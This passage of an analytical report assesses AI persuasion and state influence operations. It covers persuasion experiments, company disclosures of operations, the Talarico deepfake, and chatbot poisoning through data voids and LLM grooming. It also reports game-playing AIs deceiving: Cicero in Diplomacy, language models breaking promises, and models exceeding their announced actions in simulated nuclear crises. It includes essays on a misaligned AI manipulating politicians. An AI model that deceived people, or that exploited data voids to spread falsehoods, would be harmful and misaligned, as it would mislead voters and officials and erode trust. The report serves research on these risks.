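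Some of this conflict may come from the measurements. A model can make dozens of claims without citing anything, so a 1-to-5 rating for sources and numbers does not measure how many claims it makes. People who are already being persuaded may also lead a chatbot to suggest a next step, which would make the suggestion a result of persuasion rather than its cause. But neither point explains why GPT-5 did so much worse when told to use information. The number of claims is the best explanation for the AI's lead over the debaters, but it does not explain the results for every model and instruction.

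If it is right, the AI's lead depends on the conversation being in writing. Saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, however quickly the AI produces them. In a telephone call or a meeting, an AI might therefore do no better than an elite debater, though a state could run many copies of it at once.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI system whose ratings they had tested against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newest GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average share.

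The false claims may be a side effect of pressing models for more and more facts. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model under this pressure runs out of true ones, Waldron reports. The researchers also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test of deliberate lying, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness also doesn't always hold, since training models on earlier successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making them less persuasive.

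Participants were bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with expert humans, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An attacker would therefore gain little by lying in such conversations, because selected true claims persuade about as well and give the defender less to expose.

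### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. When Lin and colleagues contacted American voters again some weeks later, about a third of the effect on them remained, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

Most of the persuasive effect fades over longer periods. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to AI models, debaters and canvassers about policy, and 2,782 of them rated their views again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

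These figures suggest that most of the effect fades within the first month and the rest more slowly, though the studies used different models and issues. In field experiments, the effects of early canvassing also faded before election day. A state using AI to persuade voters would have to reach them shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

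The small effect that remained after ten months is evidence that participants weren't just telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, which is a common objection to these experiments. People are unlikely to keep up that kind of politeness for so long.

### From opinions to actions

A foreign power may want people to protest, donate or sign something, not merely to agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

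The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not tend to get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have detected only a strong correlation, roughly 0.5 or more in the first and 0.7 or more in the second. The same data did show a strong correlation, above 0.8, between how much people felt they had learned and how far their opinions moved, but no such correlation between how much they felt they had learned and signing.

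Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Telling it to mix techniques, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first, worked best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not support the petition, and mostly got signatures from people who already did. The Internet Research Agency's Houston rallies in 2016 were closer to getting sympathisers to act than to changing opinions.

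AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of the four experiments against expert humans, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

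### Do tailoring and dialogue help?

Researchers disagree most about tailoring a message to the listener. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 in debates with 900 people. With personal information about its opponent, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of persuading than a human without such information, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of persuading someone to 64%. But this comparison does not show how much the information added, because the two sides also differed in that one was an AI and the other a human.

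*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of tailoring and conversation separately. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to change the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on politics in schools. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on their own characteristics and beliefs. Others argued directly with the AI or had a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

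This finding on tailoring hardly conflicts with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Tailoring added 0.4 points in that larger study, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. Both results suggest that tailoring a message to a few facts about a person makes it little more persuasive. Neither study tested what an AI could do with years of someone's private messages.

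Studies conflict on whether talking with an AI is more persuasive than reading a message from it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and the gain for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. These gains were roughly half the effect of the message alone. A proportional gain in Argyle and colleagues' study would have been between 1 and 2 points, close to the smallest difference they could detect.

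The content of the conversations may also explain some of the gap, because conversation may help mainly by letting an AI present more facts. Argyle and colleagues checked that their AI made much the same arguments in every format, and the exchanges took a few minutes at most. The motivational interview, which gave people no new information, was often the least persuasive. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI had nine minutes on average to present facts.

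### Beyond paid volunteers

All these experiments paid people for their time. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it unclear how far people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The chatbot canvass in the 2026 midterms got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. If each voter who replied had moved as far as a participant who talked to AI in the contest with experts, average opinion among everyone targeted would have moved by 0.22 points at first, and by 0.03 points ten months later.

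Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and it is uncertain whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. A concealed operation might meet less resistance at first, but it would risk a backlash if people found out.

People risk nothing by changing their answer on a 0 to 100 scale, and the donors in the fundraising experiment could lose at most £1. Citizens deciding whether to accept the loss of a province, or soldiers deciding whether to obey an order, have far more at stake and would probably discuss the decision with people they trust.

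Each participant heard only from the AI. Participants could object, but nobody who knew the subject was there to answer the AI's 37 claims or make as many for the other side. In an election or an international crisis, politicians and journalists would answer such claims and make opposing ones, some with the help of their own AI.

Online volunteers are an especially poor stand-in for national leaders because leaders know the issues better. In the contest with expert humans, AI led by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. A foreign minister knows far more about a border dispute than either group knew about British policy.

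## AI influence operations observed in the world

States have used generative AI in propaganda for several years, mostly for routine tasks in operations that people plan and run. The best public evidence comes from AI companies, which find and ban operators who misuse their models and publish case studies about them. The companies can see an operator's requests to a model, but they usually can't track the resulting material once it leaves their platform.

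Anthropic and OpenAI both rate these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is for material confined to one community on one platform. An operation reaches the higher categories only if news media or well-known people pick up its material, and Category Six only if it prompts a policy response or creates a risk of violence. The scale measures spread, so a rumour that a government has to deny can score higher than one that convinces ten thousand people but gets little attention.

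### What the companies found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which it traced to states. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines, neither of which OpenAI attributed to a particular government agency.

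| Operation | What AI did | Audience reached | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic (Russia) | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels, local news sites | 4 |
| Russian state media desks | Articles, screen captions, broadcast scripts | Existing audiences of Sputnik and RT; one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views | Not rated |
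| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Doctrine manuals, campaign plans, fake personas, posts in six languages | Mostly Persian-language channels | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (United Arab Emirates) | Reports, files on European politicians, testimony for a UN session | About 300 fake accounts; wider audience unknown | 3 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting the institute | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 |
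| Dark Clark, Latin America (Russia) | Forged leaks, scripts for fake recordings, internal reports | Social media and local news | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Edited articles, pitches to editors, comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |

In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to write items for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which employees to fire. It refused to name real people as militants, which the user had requested so that security forces would target them. The station already had a transmitter and listeners, so AI made its propaganda cheaper to produce but did not provide the audience. The same was true at Sputnik Moldova, whose former editor-in-chief used Claude to write articles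 and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the 2025 election.

The Iranian institutions used Claude mainly for planning. One of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, had it draft plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Its operator said the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director", while foreigners delivered the message. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND.

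Dark Clark has the highest rating of any operation OpenAI has reported. It was named after Mia Clark, the invented head of an invented Social Research Center. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the centre employed real Latin Americans who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government's denial is evidence that the rumour spread, but it does not show how many Bolivians believed it. No government is known to have changed its policy towards Ukraine, the operation's main target.

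The Iranian operation placed articles in outlets under the names of seven fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI's investigators thought that the Russian and Iranian campaigns both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made parts of the work easier.

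Chinese operators have used AI similarly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts that wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help with their work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

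Influence operations have not gained more readers by producing more text. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles that Anthropic examined drew little visible response.

In two of Anthropic's cases, AI held or supported conversations with particular people, which makes them closer to the laboratory experiments. An operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and talk to his contacts in his style. In the other case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the approach for mistakes.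 Anthropic does not report whether anyone changed their mind or agreed to inform.

None of these reports measures a change in opinion. A 2025 study by Morgan Wack and colleagues comes closest. It examined DCWeekly, a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using a language model in 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

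### Systems that states have planned

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University released documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents describe a system designed to collect social media data, build profiles of individuals, and generate messages through realistic fake accounts that could adjust to the response. They also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company had gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but they do not show how many people its messages reached or persuaded, and Goldstein and Benson did not show that it had run a campaign in the United States.

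The United States has similar ambitions. Also in August 2025, The Intercept reported on a document in which US Special Operations Command listed technology it hoped to acquire over the following five to seven years. The list included systems of several AI agents that could influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". The command reasoned that online debate moves too fast for its staff to keep up. No public evidence shows that it has used such a system.

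### The Talarico video

The best-known foreign operation of the 2026 US midterm elections targeted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video appeared on X in which a man claiming to be a former student accused Talarico of abusing him. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. The man whose identity it used said he was not the person in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026).

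*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a partisan newsletter, reports that someone opened the account in September with the man's name and photograph and left it unused for a month. Fifteen automated accounts then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers also shared it. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

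Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that public attributions connect the group to Russian military intelligence. In 2024 the group spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), the group also made false claims about two other Democratic Senate candidates in 2026.

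The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the video's false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, though the pages it cited did not mention the matter. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

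Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the chatbots made the accusation seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. She is probably right about authority. Her point about audience is weaker, because nobody has published a count of how many people asked the chatbots about it. Most people who asked had presumably heard the accusation already, so the chatbots more likely confirmed it for people who were unsure than introduced it to new people.

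No published study shows how the video affected votes. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if each of the 850,000 first-day views had come from a different one, the video would have reached less than 5% of them that day. Many viewers must have lived elsewhere or watched it twice.

### How chatbots come to repeat propaganda

A chatbot usually answers a question about recent news by searching the web and summarising what it finds. If the question is about an accusation made a few hours ago, the search may find only the original claim and posts repeating it. Researchers call this lack of other coverage a data void. News organisations and fact-checkers fill it when they publish, but that can take a day, so an attacker can create a data void just before a vote by timing the accusation.

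Attackers can also plant material for AI systems to find, a practice known as LLM (large language model) grooming. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently more for search engines and AI models than for human readers. Some of this text may enter the training data for new models, and some turns up when existing models search the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had promoted. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, often citing Pravda sites directly, as Lawfare describes. Because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was pushing, the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

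Chatbots correct false claims more reliably when reliable reports exist. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and sources aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. NPR later asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them corrected the premise (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Journalists had covered the attack by then, whereas the Talarico accusation was less than a day old when chatbots repeated it. This suggests that timing matters more than the volume of planted text, though the two tests used different questions.

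It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited from them by accident. A more capable AI could exploit data voids on purpose by predicting what people will ask after an event, then publishing dozens of pages that look independent and give the same false answer. A chatbot that counted each page as separate confirmation would make the same mistake as the German analysts who trusted Garbo's invented agents.

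### Why the laboratory effects have not appeared

AI moves opinions by more than ten points in the laboratory, but Tadepalli finds little sign of this in elections or foreign operations. Simon's explanation is that it is hard to win people's attention and change settled opinions. The limited evidence from the midterms supports both. Few voters answered the chatbot canvass, and the Talarico video drew its audience with a familiar kind of shocking accusation. A cheap actor and a camera could have produced the same story, as they did in earlier Storm-1516 videos.

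Linch's estimate, published with Forethought in October 2026, puts present systems between the median human and the median professional, which fits both kinds of evidence. AI out-argues world champions, but the estimate covers persuasion in Linch's broad sense, and a short written conversation with a paid volunteer tests little besides arguing. In the operations that the companies caught, people still chose the message and the target, and AI mostly did the work of junior staff.

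The lack of observed effects is limited evidence, because investigators see only part of the activity. An AI company can search its own users' accounts, but outsiders cannot monitor an operator who runs an open model on a private computer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators also divide their work among several models. One company may therefore see only a harmless-looking translation. However, Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases to publish, and most of those had still found little genuine audience. A hidden campaign that swayed millions would probably leave some trace on social media or in polls, but private conversations with a few hundred officials might leave none.

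Slow adoption is a stronger explanation. None of the influence operations in Anthropic's report used Fable or Mythos, its most capable families of models. Most of the operators fitted AI into an existing routine of writing, translating and reporting, as offices do with new tools. Their managers may also reward high view counts rather than persuasion. A platform built by a Turkish company for use in Malaysian politics let its operators order a million artificial views for a politician, which would look impressive in a report but persuade few voters.

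In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and learn from people's reactions. Such a swarm could build relationships for months before trying to persuade anyone. This is the most important possibility, but it is untested. The MEK-linked operation had some of these features, including a shared agent with its own memory and live conversations under a stolen identity, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had an effect. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

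The operations documented so far are fairly good evidence that AI-written propaganda achieves little when it has no audience of its own. None of them has combined the best models, a long-term plan and direct conversations, so they are poor evidence of what a capable state could do with all three.

### From a laboratory effect to an electorate

How far an AI shifts public opinion depends heavily on the size of its audience. As an illustration, suppose an AI moves the people it talks to by 13 points on a 100-point scale, 40% of the effect lasts until a vote, and 2% of the electorate talks to it. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 13 × 0.40 × 0.02, or about 0.1 points. The other rows below change one or more of these assumptions.

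| Situation | Immediate effect (pp) | Persistence | Reach | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 13 | 40% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Vote ten months later | 13 | 14% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Well-known presidential candidates | 3.9 | 40% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Ten times the reach | 13 | 40% | 20% | 1.04 |
| Popular chatbot with slanted answers | 3.25 | 40% | 50% | 0.65 |
| The same chatbot, used regularly | 3.25 | 100% | 50% | 1.63 |

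Even 0.1 points can matter in a very close vote. If 0.1 points meant that one voter in a thousand switched sides, the gap between two candidates would change by 0.2 points. That would have reversed the 2000 presidential result in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of about six million, but not the 2016 result in Michigan, which Donald Trump won by 0.23 points. Assuming that this many voters would switch is generous, and the attacker would also have to guess beforehand which contest would be that close.

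The last two rows are for a case where half the electorate already consults one chatbot and a subtle slant has only a quarter of the effect of open persuasion. Because people already use the chatbot, the attacker doesn't have to win their attention, and regular use could renew the effect before it fades. Even this weaker persuasion would then move average opinion about sixteen times as far as in the starting case.

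A state could get that position by owning a popular chatbot or by pressuring the company that owns one. Planting text on the web would give it much less control, because the text affects only questions that few reliable sources answer. A slant wide enough to shift a national vote would also appear in very many answers, and anyone could compare them with a rival chatbot's answers to the same questions.

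## Games, crisis simulations and the upper limit of persuasion

Games, unlike real influence operations, let researchers set AI against an opponent who also plans several moves ahead, repeat the contest thousands of times and record every bluff and broken promise.

### Why game programs bluff

Poker programs bluff because a player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every bet. Suppose there is £100 in the pot, and the bettor has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. The bettor may bet another £100, and the opponent must then match it or fold. If the bettor bets only on good hands, a sensible opponent always folds, and the bettor wins £50 on average. If the bettor also bets on half of the worthless hands, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who matches the bet loses £100 two times in three and wins £200 one time in three, which on average is no better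 than folding. The bettor's average winnings rise to £75.

Bluffing in poker works even if the opponent knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs. The opponent is right about the odds but has too little information to respond well. Operation Fortitude depended on German commanders believing something untrue, so skill at poker is weak evidence of skill at that kind of deception.

Poker programs learn how often to bluff by playing against copies of themselves, and they have beaten professionals since 2017. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, took longer because it has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. Google DeepMind's DeepNash reached third place on the Gravon playing site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Vincent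 de Boer, a former world champion, had never seen a program come close to beating an experienced player before he faced DeepNash, and that he then expected it to do very well at the World Championship. By late 2025 another program, Ataraxos, was far better than the top human players.

### Diplomacy, where players can talk

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, with nothing binding them to their promises. Meta's Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Its developers had tried to make it honest by tying its messages to the moves it planned, but it still misled people. In one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move against England, then assured England of its protection.

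A machine can be an outstanding strategist without being a good persuader. Cicero won more through its moves than through its talk. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and found that it consistently outplayed them but was poor at deception and persuasion. Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of Diplomacy without talking. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced players avoid, such as building a navy early as Germany, traditionally a land power.

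General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they broke 60 to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, and kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. These broken promises don't show that the models are good at deception, because a model may have changed its plan or lost track of it, and a lie helps only if the other player believes it. Most studies can't settle the question because they focus on who won and pay little attention to the conversations, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out.

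Models also seem better at deceiving than at noticing deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites this result for models trained to reason at length, and similar results from party games in which players try to identify a hidden traitor. If the result also holds outside games, two governments that both rely on AI advisers could find it easier to fool each other.

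### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested something closer to statecraft by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a test of an alliance, a race for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

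On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only written descriptions of them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error (points) |
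|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 |

Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time when it chose low-level actions. When it chose actions scored between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt. Payne regards the pattern as deliberate trust-building. However, in the private reasoning he quotes for one turn when Claude exceeded its announcement, Claude explains why it went further than it expected its opponent to go and does not mention a plan to mislead.

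GPT-5.2 produced the most dramatic surprise. For 18 turns of one game it showed restraint, sometimes threatening more force than it used. On the nineteenth it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had just forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of empty threats. Egypt's repeated call-ups of reservists before October 1973 similarly led Israel to discount the signs of an attack. But Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise, and its announcement on the final turn matched the level of force it chose.

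The models often judged one another accurately until an opponent changed its behaviour. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, then forecast only a threat and lost. GPT-5.2 mistook Claude's habit of going further than it had announced for a lack of self-control. An adviser that could list every danger and still make the wrong forecast would be of limited use in a crisis.

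The design of the game explains some of the behaviour. Payne required an announcement separate from the action, so every model had an opportunity to bluff on every turn. The briefing described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, though Payne notes that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. The rules gave territory to the side that took the more extreme action, which makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight available concessions. The samples are also small. An evenly matched player would lose four games out of four about one time in sixteen.

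No human took part in Payne's games, so they can't show whether a model could deceive or predict a human leader. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. States that rehearse their plans on simulated leaders may therefore misjudge how real ones would act. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but they were models and didn't risk losing cities or have to answer to voters.

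### Why skill at games may not transfer

Game programs become superhuman when the rules are fixed, winning is clearly defined, and the program can start a new game immediately. Statecraft doesn't offer these conditions. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game in which players can't fully see their opponents. Their simulator can generate over 40 million frames of play a second on one graphics chip. After seven days of training on four chips, the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

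Governments get far less practice than game-playing programs. Reliably detecting that one approach wins 55% of contests and another 50% would take about 780 contests, even if the 50% figure were already known. A program can play that many in moments, whereas the great powers have had perhaps a few dozen serious crises with one another since 1945, no two alike. It is also hard to tell who won a crisis. The 1953 coup in Iran, for example, looked like a success for 25 years, until the Iranian revolution. An opponent in a real crisis can also make moves that no game designer included, such as bringing in an ally or leaking the negotiations to the press.

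The Generals.io program also lost 26% of its games against one of the two humans and 36% against the other. This record is superhuman, but a state with similar odds would still be taking a large risk if it depended on winning one particular crisis.

AI systems can get better practice at persuading people in conversation than at handling crises. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay from the time of GPT-3, calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as researchers used for training in the largest British experiments. The essay acknowledges that people's answers straight after a chat may not reflect what they will believe or do later. A system trained on those answers could become excellent at producing opinions that fade within a month. Follow-up surveys would help, but trials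 on this scale would be impossible with foreign ministers.

Tadepalli connects this to the broader question of whether AI's rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks that are hard to grade. He considers persuasion a rare case in which researchers can compare test results with real-world events, and so far the two do not match.

### Is there an upper limit?

Writing for Forethought in December 2026, Linch argued that AI can become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders and is reasonably likely to do so soon. He added that recent progress had made him think AI is somewhat less likely to reach that level before it can do all of AI research by itself.

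The argument that AI could become far more persuasive than people rests on advantages that no person has. An AI can know more than any diplomat about every subject under discussion. It doesn't get tired or take offence, and it can run as thousands of copies that can all improve from what each learns in millions of conversations. It could also adopt a different manner with each listener. If five human persuaders each had an independent 20% chance of winning over a given person, a system that could imitate all five would have a 67% chance of finding one that worked. Experiments on tailoring messages have so far given little support to the idea that adapting to each listener would help.

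Binder thinks honest deal-making alone would take AI past human levels. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s with almost no formal authority. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as things to trade and learned which senators needed money, votes or local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he became immensely powerful. An AI could keep track of far more people and search far more possible bargains. But Johnson had seats to offer, and a foreign power's AI would need something comparable.

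An AI might also gain influence by being right. *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive* imagines a politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, suffers the consequences, and later believes the same AI when it falsely accuses a trusted adviser. A commenter on the essay objects that politicians have long listened to biased human experts without those experts capturing governments. The essay's author replies that those politicians still did most of their own thinking, and that politicians might stop doing so. Both seem right, the commenter about human experts and the author about AI. This kind of influence depends more on the target's reliance on the AI than on the AI's eloquence, and few governments would knowingly rely on a rival's AI.

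On the other side, *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should have left few easy ways of manipulating people for an AI to find. People who were easy to manipulate would have lost out to those who weren't, and good manipulators would have prospered. Mathematical talent probably mattered much less for survival, so AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how persuasive it will be. MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control research of the 1950s and 1960s, also produced little. But the essay applies the argument mainly to short encounters with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and spouses change each other's minds far more, and human persuaders have only had time to befriend a limited number of people.

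Experiments support a low upper limit on persuasion in one respect. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as coached debaters. If AI's lead comes from saying more, each sentence may already be about as persuasive as it can be. That inference rests on 2025 and 2026 models arguing about British policy, and saying more is still a real advantage wherever people are willing to read.

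People can also stop listening. A head of government can end a call or refuse to negotiate, and then better arguments do not help.

Finally, some political outcomes may be impossible to predict. Suppose a plan depends on ten reactions in a row, and chance makes it impossible to predict each one with more than 90% accuracy. Even a superhuman planner would then foresee the whole sequence only about 35% of the time. A planner can adjust after each step of a long campaign, so this limit matters more for a single elaborate deception, which may allow no second attempt.

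### Whether a slight edge would be enough

AI may not need to be much better than the best humans if it can use a small advantage very often. A state with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,001 small, independent contests, such as votes in international bodies or bids for contracts, has about a 90% chance of winning the majority. Binder suggests that small advantages might also compound, because each successful deal brings money and information that help with the next, though he accepts that competing AIs could limit the gains.

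This arithmetic holds only if the contests are largely independent. If one exposed operation made every government suspicious, the state could lose hundreds of contests at once. A slight edge also does little in a single confrontation over territory, where a 52% chance of winning is still close to even. It could more plausibly leave a rival with fewer friends over ten or twenty years than make it surrender a province, and a rival losing that steadily would have time to notice.

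### What would tell the two sides apart

*Risks from AI persuasion* proposes a demanding test. Researchers warn people that an AI may lie to them and show them fake evidence, then let them talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, several days later, about half of them still prefer it to other sources of information. Passing would be strong evidence against the evolutionary argument, because the listeners would be on their guard and free to leave.

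A cheaper test would repeat the contest with coached debaters for each new generation of models, always holding the AI to human speed and length. If the AI's lead stayed near zero while the models improved greatly at other work, that would favour the low-ceiling view. A lead that grew to five or ten points and lasted for months would favour the high-ceiling view. To learn about leaders, researchers would have to put experienced officials through many simulated crises against either an AI or an expert human negotiator, without telling them which. The high-ceiling view predicts that the officials would concede more to the AI, even after several rounds to learn its methods.

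## Profiling and manipulating individual leaders

An attacker who wants to persuade or deceive a particular head of government has to predict how that person will react. Intelligence services usually can't interview foreign leaders or give them personality tests, so they assess these leaders from a distance.

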